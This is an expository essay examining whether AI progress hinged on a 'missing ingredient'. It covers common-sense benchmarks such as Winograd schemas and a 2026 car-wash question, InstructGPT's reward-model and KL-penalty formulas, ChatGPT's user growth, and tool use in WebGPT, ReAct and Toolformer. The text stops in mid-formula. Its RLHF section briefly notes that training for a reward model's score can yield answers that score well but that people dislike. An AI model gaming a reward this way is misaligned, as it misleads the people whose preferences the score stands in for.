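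Marcus came closest to claiming a jump in a 2018 remark about children, who set themselves tasks such as climbing through the gap in a chair and then work out how to do them. If AI systems could set their own goals and solve problems at that level of abstraction, he wrote, "major progress might quickly follow". This ability was not one of his ten items. He hedged the forecast with "might", and it concerns the pace of progress after the ingredient arrives. His dated prediction, made in 2020, was about opinion. He predicted that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning had done without symbol manipulation for so long.

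So if common sense arrives and usefulness keeps rising at its old rate, that would count against someone who had called common sense the last missing piece, but not against Marcus or Lake. Yudkowsky and Tyre defend the possibility of a jump, but they have mostly not committed to one ingredient, and neither Marcus nor Lake lists candidates such as long-term memory and continual learning separately. We can use the later record to test the critics' claims about mechanisms fairly directly, but on jumps we can test only the general form of the missing-piece argument.

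### Tests and later verdicts

Lake and colleagues set the clearest tests, because they published human results for machines to match and asked that machines use as little training data as people do. But passing would not show which ingredients a system had, since it could learn the Atari game Frostbite in two hours without intuitive psychology.

Marcus suggested four challenges in 2018: answering open-ended questions about any video or text, answering school science questions that require inference, playing many games while carrying knowledge from one to the next, and building things such as tents or IKEA shelves from instructions. He didn't set passing scores, and he thought no single challenge was likely to be enough. He didn't match the challenges to particular limits, though some clearly belong with transfer, inference or common sense.

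In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Marcus stood by his 2012 statement that the most powerful systems use deep learning as only one element among many. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he called another of his critiques "right on the money". He would change little in it except to update the examples and slightly soften the title, and he thought it increasingly likely that language models on their own were not the answer to AGI. The need for new examples matters more than he allows. If newer models no longer fail on the old ones, then critics can keep making the same general complaint even after every failure they first cited has been fixed.

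| Ingredient | Named by | Year | Test offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how that rules cannot capture | Dreyfus | 1965 onwards | None with a pass mark |
| Intuitive physics and psychology | Lake and colleagues | 2016 | Frostbite with about as much practice as a person, and with new goals |
| Compositionality and causality | Lake and colleagues | 2016 | Recognise, draw and take apart a new character after one example |
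| Learning to learn | Lake and colleagues | 2016 | Both of the above |
| Learning from little data | Marcus | 2018 | None of its own |
| Transfer | Marcus | 2018 | Many games, with learning carried between them; no pass mark |
| Hierarchical structure | Marcus | 2018 | None |
| Open-ended inference | Marcus | 2018 | Questions about any video or text; school science; no pass mark |
| Prior knowledge and common sense | Marcus | 2018 | School science; building from instructions; no pass mark |
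| Causation | Marcus | 2018 | None of its own |
| Transparency, coping with change, trustworthiness, ease of engineering | Marcus | 2018 | None |
| Symbol manipulation joined to learning | Marcus | 2020 | Copy odd numbers after training on even ones |
| Large-scale knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models | Marcus | 2020 | Everyday questions such as the frogs and the dry cleaning; no pass mark |

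## Common sense, 1959 to 2023

To supply the common sense he called for, McCarthy (1960) proposed the "advice taker" in *Programs with Common Sense*. This program would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, deduce new sentences from them, and carry out any instruction it deduced. He had presented the idea at a conference in England in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, though 1959 is the usual date.

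In McCarthy's example, a man is at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program has sentences stating that his car is at home, and that people can walk around a home and drive around a county. It should deduce that he must walk to the car and then drive to the airport. McCarthy said a program had common sense if it could draw a wide enough range of such immediate conclusions for itself.

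The design didn't specify who would write all the sentences. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter them by hand. His staff typed in facts so obvious that few books state them, such as that a mother is older than her child. Lenat expected that with enough hand-written knowledge, the program would be able to read ordinary text and pick up the rest. Over decades, Cyc grew to hold millions of statements, but it never became able to learn the rest by reading.

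### The trophy and the suitcase

By 2010 the field still had no good test of common sense. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed one based on pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after an example Terry Winograd published in 1972. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a collection of these schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

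Only one word differs between the two sentences, so grammar doesn't help. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets only one of the pair right. Word associations shouldn't help either, since trophies and suitcases both come in large and small sizes. The designers rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast," since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Getting both sentences right therefore seems to require knowledge about the world, in this case that a thing won't fit into a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small.

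Each question used one sentence from a pair, chosen at random, so guessing would score 50%. People usually score between 90% and 96%.

### Scores from 2016 to 2023

The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016, using 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from existing texts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that most of the six entrants had programmed in only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. The best system scored 58%. According to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prizes and cancelled the second round.

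Language models made the hand-written knowledge unnecessary. A researcher can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and see which version the model rates as more probable. Scores rose further when researchers fine-tuned the models by training them on similar problems.

Two harder tests followed in 2019. For WinoGrande, paid online workers wrote about 44,000 problems resembling Winograd schemas, and a filtering program removed those that simpler statistical methods could solve. HellaSwag describes an everyday scene and offers four possible endings. In one scene, a woman tries to wash a dog that keeps running away, and the right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it escapes again. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and HellaSwag kept those that fooled other models but not people.

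| Date | System | Winograd schemas | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| – | People | 92% | 94% | Over 95% |
| 2017 | Neural network, no pre-trained language model | 53% | – | – |
| 2018 | Small custom-built language models | 64% | – | – |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 71% | – | – |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% | – | 47% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, an improved BERT, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90% | 79% | – |
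| May 2020 | GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 88% | 78% | 79% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, fine-tuned on several common-sense tests | – | 91% | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 87.5% | 95% |

The Winograd score had been rising by about 10 points a year since 2017, and then it rose 17.6 points in the six months to November 2019. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of a little over one year of progress at the earlier rate, though that rate is based on very few results. The likely cause is that RoBERTa had been trained on about 40,000 examples of the same sort of puzzle.

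GPT-3 came within two points of that score without any such practice, which suggests that general training on text could account for most of the score. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, with no solved examples in the prompt, the smallest scored 34%, a version with 1.3 billion parameters scored 55%, and the largest scored 79%. Scores rose with each increase in size, so it would be hard to pick the size at which common sense appeared.

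The form of the question mattered too. In 2018 GLUE, a set of language tests, included some Winograd schemas rewritten as true-or-false questions. For example, a system was given the sentence about the trophy and asked whether it was true that the trophy is too large. Systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. In 2019 Kocijan and other researchers found that a model did much better when they changed the problems back into questions about pronouns. By June 2019 a system had reached 89% on these problems.

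### A test passed without the ability

Kocijan and colleagues wrote as interested parties. Ernest Davis of New York University had made most of the schemas, Leora Morgenstern had helped launch the challenge, and Gary Marcus had put common sense on his 2018 list of what deep learning lacked. They accepted that machines had largely beaten the test but denied that the machines had acquired the ability it was meant to measure.

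One reason is that the schemas tested common sense less well than they seemed to. Another group had found that word associations could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, which suggests the roof because roofs are repaired more often than trees. WinoGrande was more vulnerable to this shortcut, and some of its problems barely made sense. Models that chose the right noun often failed to identify the correct explanation. When other researchers tightened the scoring and corrected for flaws in the data, the models' scores fell significantly.

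Some people had expected this. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis by email in 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without advancing understanding. Another researcher remarked that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

Kocijan and colleagues blamed their own reasoning most. They had assumed that a machine would have to work out what "it" means the way people do, by using common sense, and by their own account this assumption was false.

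Kocijan and colleagues' case is strongest against the fine-tuned systems. They acknowledged that the study with tighter scoring did not cover models like GPT-3, which had no special training in pronouns. Leaked answers cannot explain all of the progress either, because the 89% result came on previously unpublished schemas, where people scored 96%. The larger problem is that critics can call any test a poor proxy once a machine passes it. But Kocijan and colleagues did say they would be more convinced by a system that could give free-form answers about a long document or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Both became ordinary uses of chatbots soon afterwards.

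### Grape juice and the table saw

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis tried a different approach and wrote awkward little stories for GPT-3 to finish. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. They concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model had no idea what it was talking about, and published all 157 trials separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*.

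In one story, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw, which is fixed into a bench and can't be used on a standing door.

Marcus and Davis judged 71 answers successful, 70 failed and 16 flawed, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the stories to be difficult, dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 had handled well, and included near-duplicates. They asked other researchers not to use the set to measure progress.

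The individual answers are more informative than the totals. GPT-3 answered most prompts twice, once always choosing its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. The table-saw answer came from the first setting. With the second, GPT-3 said that the host would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. When the cranberry juice contained bleach, GPT-3 did better with the first setting, where the drinker ended up in hospital, than with the second, where he took another gulp and found that it tasted fine. A single failure therefore showed that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

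Later results on these prompts are hard to interpret. In March 2022 the blog post *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* reported asking GPT-3 some old questions again, including several of Marcus and Davis's. One of the blogger's own questions concerned a spurious correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and events abroad. GPT-3 had earlier given varied, nonsensical answers about the prices of corn and krill, but now it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The blogger wondered whether OpenAI had doctored the answers.

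A model can be trained on a published question without anyone intending it, because the question and an essay explaining the right answer can both end up in its training text. But by 2022 OpenAI was also training its models on human-written examples of good answers, which could have improved their replies to unpublished questions too. Fresh questions of the same kind can distinguish these explanations, whereas either one could account for correct answers to the old prompts. People later bet on whether larger models would keep failing such fresh questions.

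### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026 a new question of this kind became well known: I want to wash my car, and the car wash is 100 metres away, so should I walk or drive? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reported that every major model tested recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, got it wrong in all 20 trials. The wrong answer overlooks where the car has to be, a fact very close to the one McCarthy's program was supposed to handle in 1958.

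When Jo told the model to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment on the next version, Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 100 trials with that instruction alone, but in 0% to 30% of trials when the instruction was part of a working product's much longer prompt.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 questions on the same pattern. Each describes something impossible, such as a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon, but includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, and it avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. Eight models stayed below 30%. These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions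 that a strong model had got wrong and rewrote the rest.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. They took answers in which four models had noticed the problem but gone along with the plan anyway, and asked those models about the relevant fact on its own. The models got more than 90% right. This is good evidence for those cases, but it leaves out the answers in which a model never noticed anything wrong, which made up 31% of all answers even for Opus 4.7. A general instruction to check first whether a plan was feasible also substantially raised the scores of the two models that received it.

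On a broader set of trick questions, models have caught up with people. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, with six options each. Nine people averaged 83.7%. When o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, scored 41.7%, all 13 models tested were still below the human average. Doroshenko's record, compiled in June 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%. By 8 September, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, marks its figures as unverified.

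It seems fair to call a three-point lead over nine people a tie. Each person answered 25 questions, so chance alone gives their average a margin of about five points either way. The best models' scores rose to the human level in many steps over about two years.

### Looking for the payoff

If common sense had been a missing ingredient, usefulness should have jumped when models acquired it. One difficulty in testing this is that common sense has no clear arrival date. Models came near the human score on Winograd in November 2019, on WinoGrande in 2021 and on HellaSwag in March 2023, but commercial models still failed the car-wash question in 2026.

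None of the three dates closely matches a commercial event. The fine-tuned RoBERTa that first reached 90% was a research system. GPT-3, which OpenAI planned to sell to companies from late 2020, did slightly worse on both pronoun tests. ChatGPT's rapid growth began three years after the RoBERTa result and a few months before GPT-4's HellaSwag score. Any revenue from GPT-3 or ChatGPT also depended on fluent writing, broad knowledge and much else, so no one could credit a particular share to common sense. Kocijan and colleagues thought in 2022 that successful AI applications almost always avoided the need for common sense.

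Defenders of the missing-piece argument can reply that dependable common sense has still not arrived, and the failures with long prompts partly support them. But people were already paying for models that would tell them to walk to the car wash when they wanted their car washed, so the work they paid for did not require dependable common sense.

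## Instruction tuning and ChatGPT, 2021 to 2023

The chatbots of 2023 did what users asked, an ability that sounds much simpler than common sense but that the original GPT-3 lacked. GPT-3 was a *base model*, a network that has learned only to continue text, and the text of a request can continue in many ways.

### GPT-3 and plain requests

GPT-3 could do useful work when given carefully engineered prompts, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), but plain requests often failed. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it replied with more requests of the same kind, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing how the text would continue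 "if this was text on a random webpage". A web page containing the moon landing request could easily be a list of similar exercises.

GPT-3 may have had the knowledge to answer a question even when it failed to do so. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it what a list in a short program was for. On one attempt it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped, but it answered the question about half the time.

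Users could make a good answer more likely by putting a few solved examples before the request, but results depended heavily on wording. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) compared ten wordings of a test that asks whether one statement follows from another. The wording from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%. The median for the other nine was 53%, and guessing would score about 50%.

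### FLAN and T0

Two groups published much the same remedy in autumn 2021. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) called it instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They started from 62 existing datasets of inputs paired with correct outputs. A translation dataset might pair "The dog runs" with "Le chien court". A template turns the pair into a request to translate the English sentence into French, and the model learns to produce the French sentence. The researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset, including some that reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive.

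They sorted the datasets into 12 types and tested each model only on types it had not trained on, to find out whether it had learned to follow requests in general. Their tuned model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw solved examples and FLAN used the wording that had done best on practice questions. Models that trained on the same pairs without the written requests did much worse on new tasks, so the gain did not come from extra practice alone.

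Instruction tuning helped little on tests already written as sentences to complete. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tests, which covered common sense and what pronouns refer to. Tuning also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at tasks they had not been tuned on. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity.

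Sanh and colleagues found no such size limit. Their model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and matched or beat it on 9 of 11 unfamiliar datasets. Even a version with 3 billion parameters improved. They thought the difference from the earlier result might come from T0's pre-training, which included filling in gaps in text, or from more varied requests. In one request, the user is a website administrator who wants to know whether two questions are similar enough to merge.

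### The three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI trained its version, InstructGPT, on requests from its customers and the judgments of about 40 contractors. Paul Christiano, the defender of gradual progress, co-wrote the paper.

In the first stage, contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred and y_l is the other, training minimises the average over all pairs of

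loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so the loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong. Reward models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time when tested on contractors whose rankings were not used in training. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

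In the third stage, the model from the first stage answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to raise the scores. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so training for the score alone can produce answers that score well and that people dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. The training maximises the average of

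r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the first-stage model gives to it. If training makes an answer 1,000 times more probable, the logarithm is 6.9. With OpenAI's usual β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.14 points of reward. Another term rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well, because scores on several benchmarks fell without it.

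For the largest model, the first and third stages together took about 1.8% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

### Preferences and benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Most of the requests came from people using an early InstructGPT, which could have favoured the tuned models, but the results were similar on requests written for GPT-3. The results were also similar when the contractors judging the answers had produced no training data.

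Contractors preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. This is probably because the academic datasets contained many tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Benchmark scores moved in both directions. The table compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, both at 175 billion parameters.

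| Test | Without solved examples | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one statement follows from another (RTE) | 56.3 → 66.8 | 61.4 → 76.5 |
| Endings of everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 78.1 → 80.7 | 79.1 → 82.0 |
| Winograd schemas | 74.0 → 73.1 | 79.8 → 78.8 |
| Reading questions, some unanswerable (SQuADv2) | 64.3 → 59.9 | 69.8 → 69.9 |
| Reading questions that need counting or comparing (DROP) | 27.5 → 15.2 | 35.3 → 33.3 |
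| French-to-English translation | 38.9 → 34.3 | 39.9 → 36.8 |

InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often when it had to stick to a supplied text, in 21% of answers instead of 41%. But its scores on the two common-sense tests changed by no more than 3 points, and one of them fell. Those tests alone would not have shown the change that was clear from customers' requests.

### Did tuning add ability or give access to it?

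OpenAI said its tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since so little extra training could not teach it much. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned this into the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while tuning teaches it which style to answer in. If so, a few examples should be enough. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites the result as evidence that so few examples can be enough.

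In 2024 other researchers introduced URIAL, a method that uses a well-designed prompt instead of instruction tuning to make a base model answer like an assistant. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews related evidence that tuning mostly changes the probabilities of words that carry style. It also reports that trying to force new facts into a model during tuning makes it hallucinate more.

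The InstructGPT experiment gives a rough idea of how much a prompt can improve a model's answers. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before requests to GPT-3. With the best text they found, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. On the Elo scale used to rate chess programs, that reduces the gap from about 300 points to about 155, or by roughly half. A better prompt might have reduced it further.

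The main evidence on the other side comes from tasks with right answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) tuned one model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. The specialised models did far better on their own tasks, so learning an assistant's style was not enough. But this doesn't show that the models gained a new ability. A thousand problems are very few to learn mathematics from, and they may have brought out skill that the general examples left unused.

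The RTE result is harder to explain by style. Both models' prompts included solved examples that showed what sort of answer to give, and InstructGPT still scored 15 points higher. But RTE has only 277 questions, and tuning produced no comparable gain on the other tests in the table.

Tuning could also leave an ability unchanged where model size made a large difference. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a study of how models use written criticism, tested whether GPT-3 and the instruction-tuned InstructGPT could remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3's success rate rose from 1.0% for the smallest model to 38.5% for the largest, and InstructGPT's rose from 1.6% to 35.6%.

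Part of the dispute is over definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so supporters and critics were testing different things. It redefines the hypothesis with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs the task. The hypothesis then concerns how much information someone must add to a base model before it performs a task well. A short prompt may be enough for the moon-landing request, but mathematics may require much more information, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* argues that reasoning ability may not be superficial. The same dispute later arose about reinforcement learning for reasoning.

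Current evidence suggests that instruction tuning mostly made abilities from pre-training easier to use, with some real gains on particular tasks. That makes it a good candidate for a missing component that lets a model use abilities it already has.

### When instruction following arrived

| Kind of date | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | OpenAI deployed an early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations | January 2021 |
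| Passing a test stated beforehand | Nobody had set a pass mark; FLAN's win on 20 of 25 datasets is the nearest substitute | September 2021 |
| General release | InstructGPT became the default for OpenAI's business customers and developers | 27 January 2022 |
| General release to the public | ChatGPT launched | 30 November 2022 |
| Dependable use | Assistants could usually be relied on to attempt the task requested | During 2023, as a rough judgment |

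The last date is the least certain. At launch, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know something, then answer correctly if the question was slightly reworded. It also warned of plausible but wrong answers, which people still have to check for, since an assistant can reliably attempt the right task and still do it badly.

Cruder versions came first, as Christiano's view predicts. Researchers used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents in 2017, and later to train models that summarise text. OpenAI's customers had access to a tuned model for almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

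### ChatGPT's growth

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the weekly user totals that OpenAI has announced since then.

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
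| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | About 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT launched abruptly, but most of its growth came later. It gained about 11 million weekly users a month between November 2023 and August 2024, and about 57 million a month between December 2024 and July 2025. Growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). ChatGPT neared a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. By December 2026, it had over 100 million paying customers, about one for every 12 weekly users.

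### Tuning, interface, price and base model

ChatGPT differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 in that OpenAI had tuned it to follow requests, put it in a chat window, made it free, and built it on a newer base model from the GPT-3.5 series.

Instruction tuning alone cannot explain the timing of the rush to ChatGPT in December 2022. OpenAI's business customers had already been using tuned models by default for ten months, in hundreds of applications according to Ouyang and colleagues, without a similar rush.

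The newer base model probably made the answers better, but it too had finished training in early 2022. AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) noted that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5. Many people therefore saw more than two years of progress at once.

Davinci-003, another model in the GPT-3.5 series, is a close comparison for ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered both. OpenAI had also trained davinci-003 with human feedback, but offered it mainly to developers. ChatGPT added training on conversations, a chat window that allowed follow-up questions, and free access for anyone with an account. The sudden rise in users was therefore due mostly to the interface and the price. OpenAI introduced both on the same day, so it is impossible to tell from the user numbers how much each contributed.

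Neither a chat web page nor free access would have made the untuned GPT-3 much more useful, since it answered a question about the moon landing with more questions. This fits the multiplicative model in the missing-piece argument. But these were the last factors added, and a company could have supplied them months earlier without making any model more capable.

### An ingredient missing from the lists

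Dreyfus, Lake and colleagues, and Marcus all left the ability to follow a plain request off their lists of missing ingredients. Marcus came closest in 2018, when he complained that deep learning couldn't learn from a verbal definition and proposed a test in which machines build furniture from instructions. Both points concern understanding difficult instructions, whereas GPT-3 often failed to treat even an easy request as an instruction.

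People who worked directly with language models noticed the gap. Wei and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Avia Efrat and Omer Levy on whether language models can understand instructions. Ouyang and colleagues treated the problem as one of alignment, meaning that GPT-3 was trained to predict web text, which was not what its users wanted from it.

The critics had mostly drawn up their lists by comparing machines with people. People don't usually answer a simple request with four similar ones, so the critics had little reason to look for this fault. Anyone who now names the last missing piece may likewise be overlooking something that nobody has thought to list.

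## Tool use, 2021 to 2026

A model that follows requests can still lack what it needs to carry them out. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stop changing when training ends. Without outside help, it can answer only from those weights and the text it is given, so it cannot report last week's election result unless that text includes it. If a user asks for the source of a claim, it may produce a plausible title for a work that does not exist, because it generates likely text and looks nothing up. It also does arithmetic by predicting digits, and makes mistakes that a calculator would not.

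*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) argued that larger models could at best partly overcome such limits, which is a mechanism claim, and proposed letting models use outside software. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's March 2023 announcement that it was connecting ChatGPT to outside services, cited an OpenAI working paper which found that models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them. *OpenAI*, an article in Every, guessed that everyone would soon be using ChatGPT with plugins, or something like it, almost every day. OpenAI shut the plugins down about a year after launching them.

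### A tool call step by step

A language model only produces text, so another program has to act on what it writes. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) uses a question about the weather as an example, which would go through these steps:

1. A developer declares a function by giving its name, purpose and inputs. Here it is get_current_weather, which needs a location and a unit.
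2. The developer's program sends this declaration to the model along with the user's question, "What's the weather like in Boston?"
3. The model either answers directly or writes a tool call, which names the function and fills in the inputs, Boston and Fahrenheit.
4. The program reads the call and runs the function.
5. The program adds the result, say 54 degrees, to the text in front of the model.
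6. The model writes its answer or makes another call.

The model may call a function it doesn't need, pick the wrong one, fill in the wrong city or misread the result. Such errors add up over several calls, as they do over the hours of a long task, so tools could also be of little use until the model's error rate falls below some threshold.

### WebGPT and ReAct

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. It then wrote a command, such as one to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The quoted passages became references for the final answer, so that human judges could check it without doing their own research.

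To teach GPT-3 these commands, OpenAI trained it on about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser. People also compared pairs of the model's answers, and OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, as it did for InstructGPT. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest.

Judges preferred these answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the forum Reddit 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues gave the Reddit result less weight, partly because many questions there attract only a few careless replies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. Davidson and colleagues estimated that learning to browse improved performance on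 one question-answering test as much as increasing training compute more than 13-fold. By December 2021, a model could usefully chain up to 100 browsing actions, though only for one kind of task and after a lot of human instruction.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) mostly avoided training the model. It gave Google's PaLM model a few worked examples that alternated between a written thought, an action and the action's result. In the question-answering tests, the model could open a Wikipedia entry, find a phrase in it or submit an answer. As a thought, it might write that the entry gave no founding date and suggest another entry to try.

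ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, scored lower on HotpotQA than chain of thought without tools (27.4% against 29.4%), although the questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia entries. In a sample of wrong answers, made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none with ReAct. Bad reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, often because it repeated the same thought and action in a loop, and unhelpful searches caused another 23%. The best result, 35.1%, came from using ReAct first and switching to a majority vote among 21 chains of thought when ReAct found no answer. The vote alone scored 33.4%, so adding ReAct raised the score by 1.7 points.

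ReAct did much better in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. With the best of six prompts it completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best prompt that had actions but no thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the tasks, rather than to the thoughts. It reports that even using synonyms in the examples could hurt the method's performance. If so, the score is weaker evidence of planning than it appears.

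Smaller models needed training to use a search tool well. With prompting alone, ReAct, which uses a search tool, was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA for PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. After training on 3,000 successful runs, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 62-billion-parameter model, whichever of the four methods the larger model used.

### How Toolformer labelled its own training text

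Toolformer needed only a handful of human demonstrations for each tool, compared with thousands for WebGPT, because it produced the rest of its training examples itself. Schick and colleagues started with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system that was itself a language model.

To prepare the training text, the researchers showed GPT-J a few examples of tool calls inserted into sentences, then had it suggest places for calls in ordinary web text and write several candidates for each place. They ran all the calls and kept only those whose results made the next few words easier to predict. They then trained GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls in it.

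The rule for keeping a call uses prediction loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually follow. For a call at position i in a text x₁ … xₙ, the loss is

L(z) = −Σ w_(j−i) log p(x_j | z, x₁ … x_(j−1)), summed over j from i to n

Here z is whatever the researchers put in front of the text, and w is a weight that falls to zero after five tokens (words or word fragments). The result therefore has to help almost immediately. They computed two values:

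- L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
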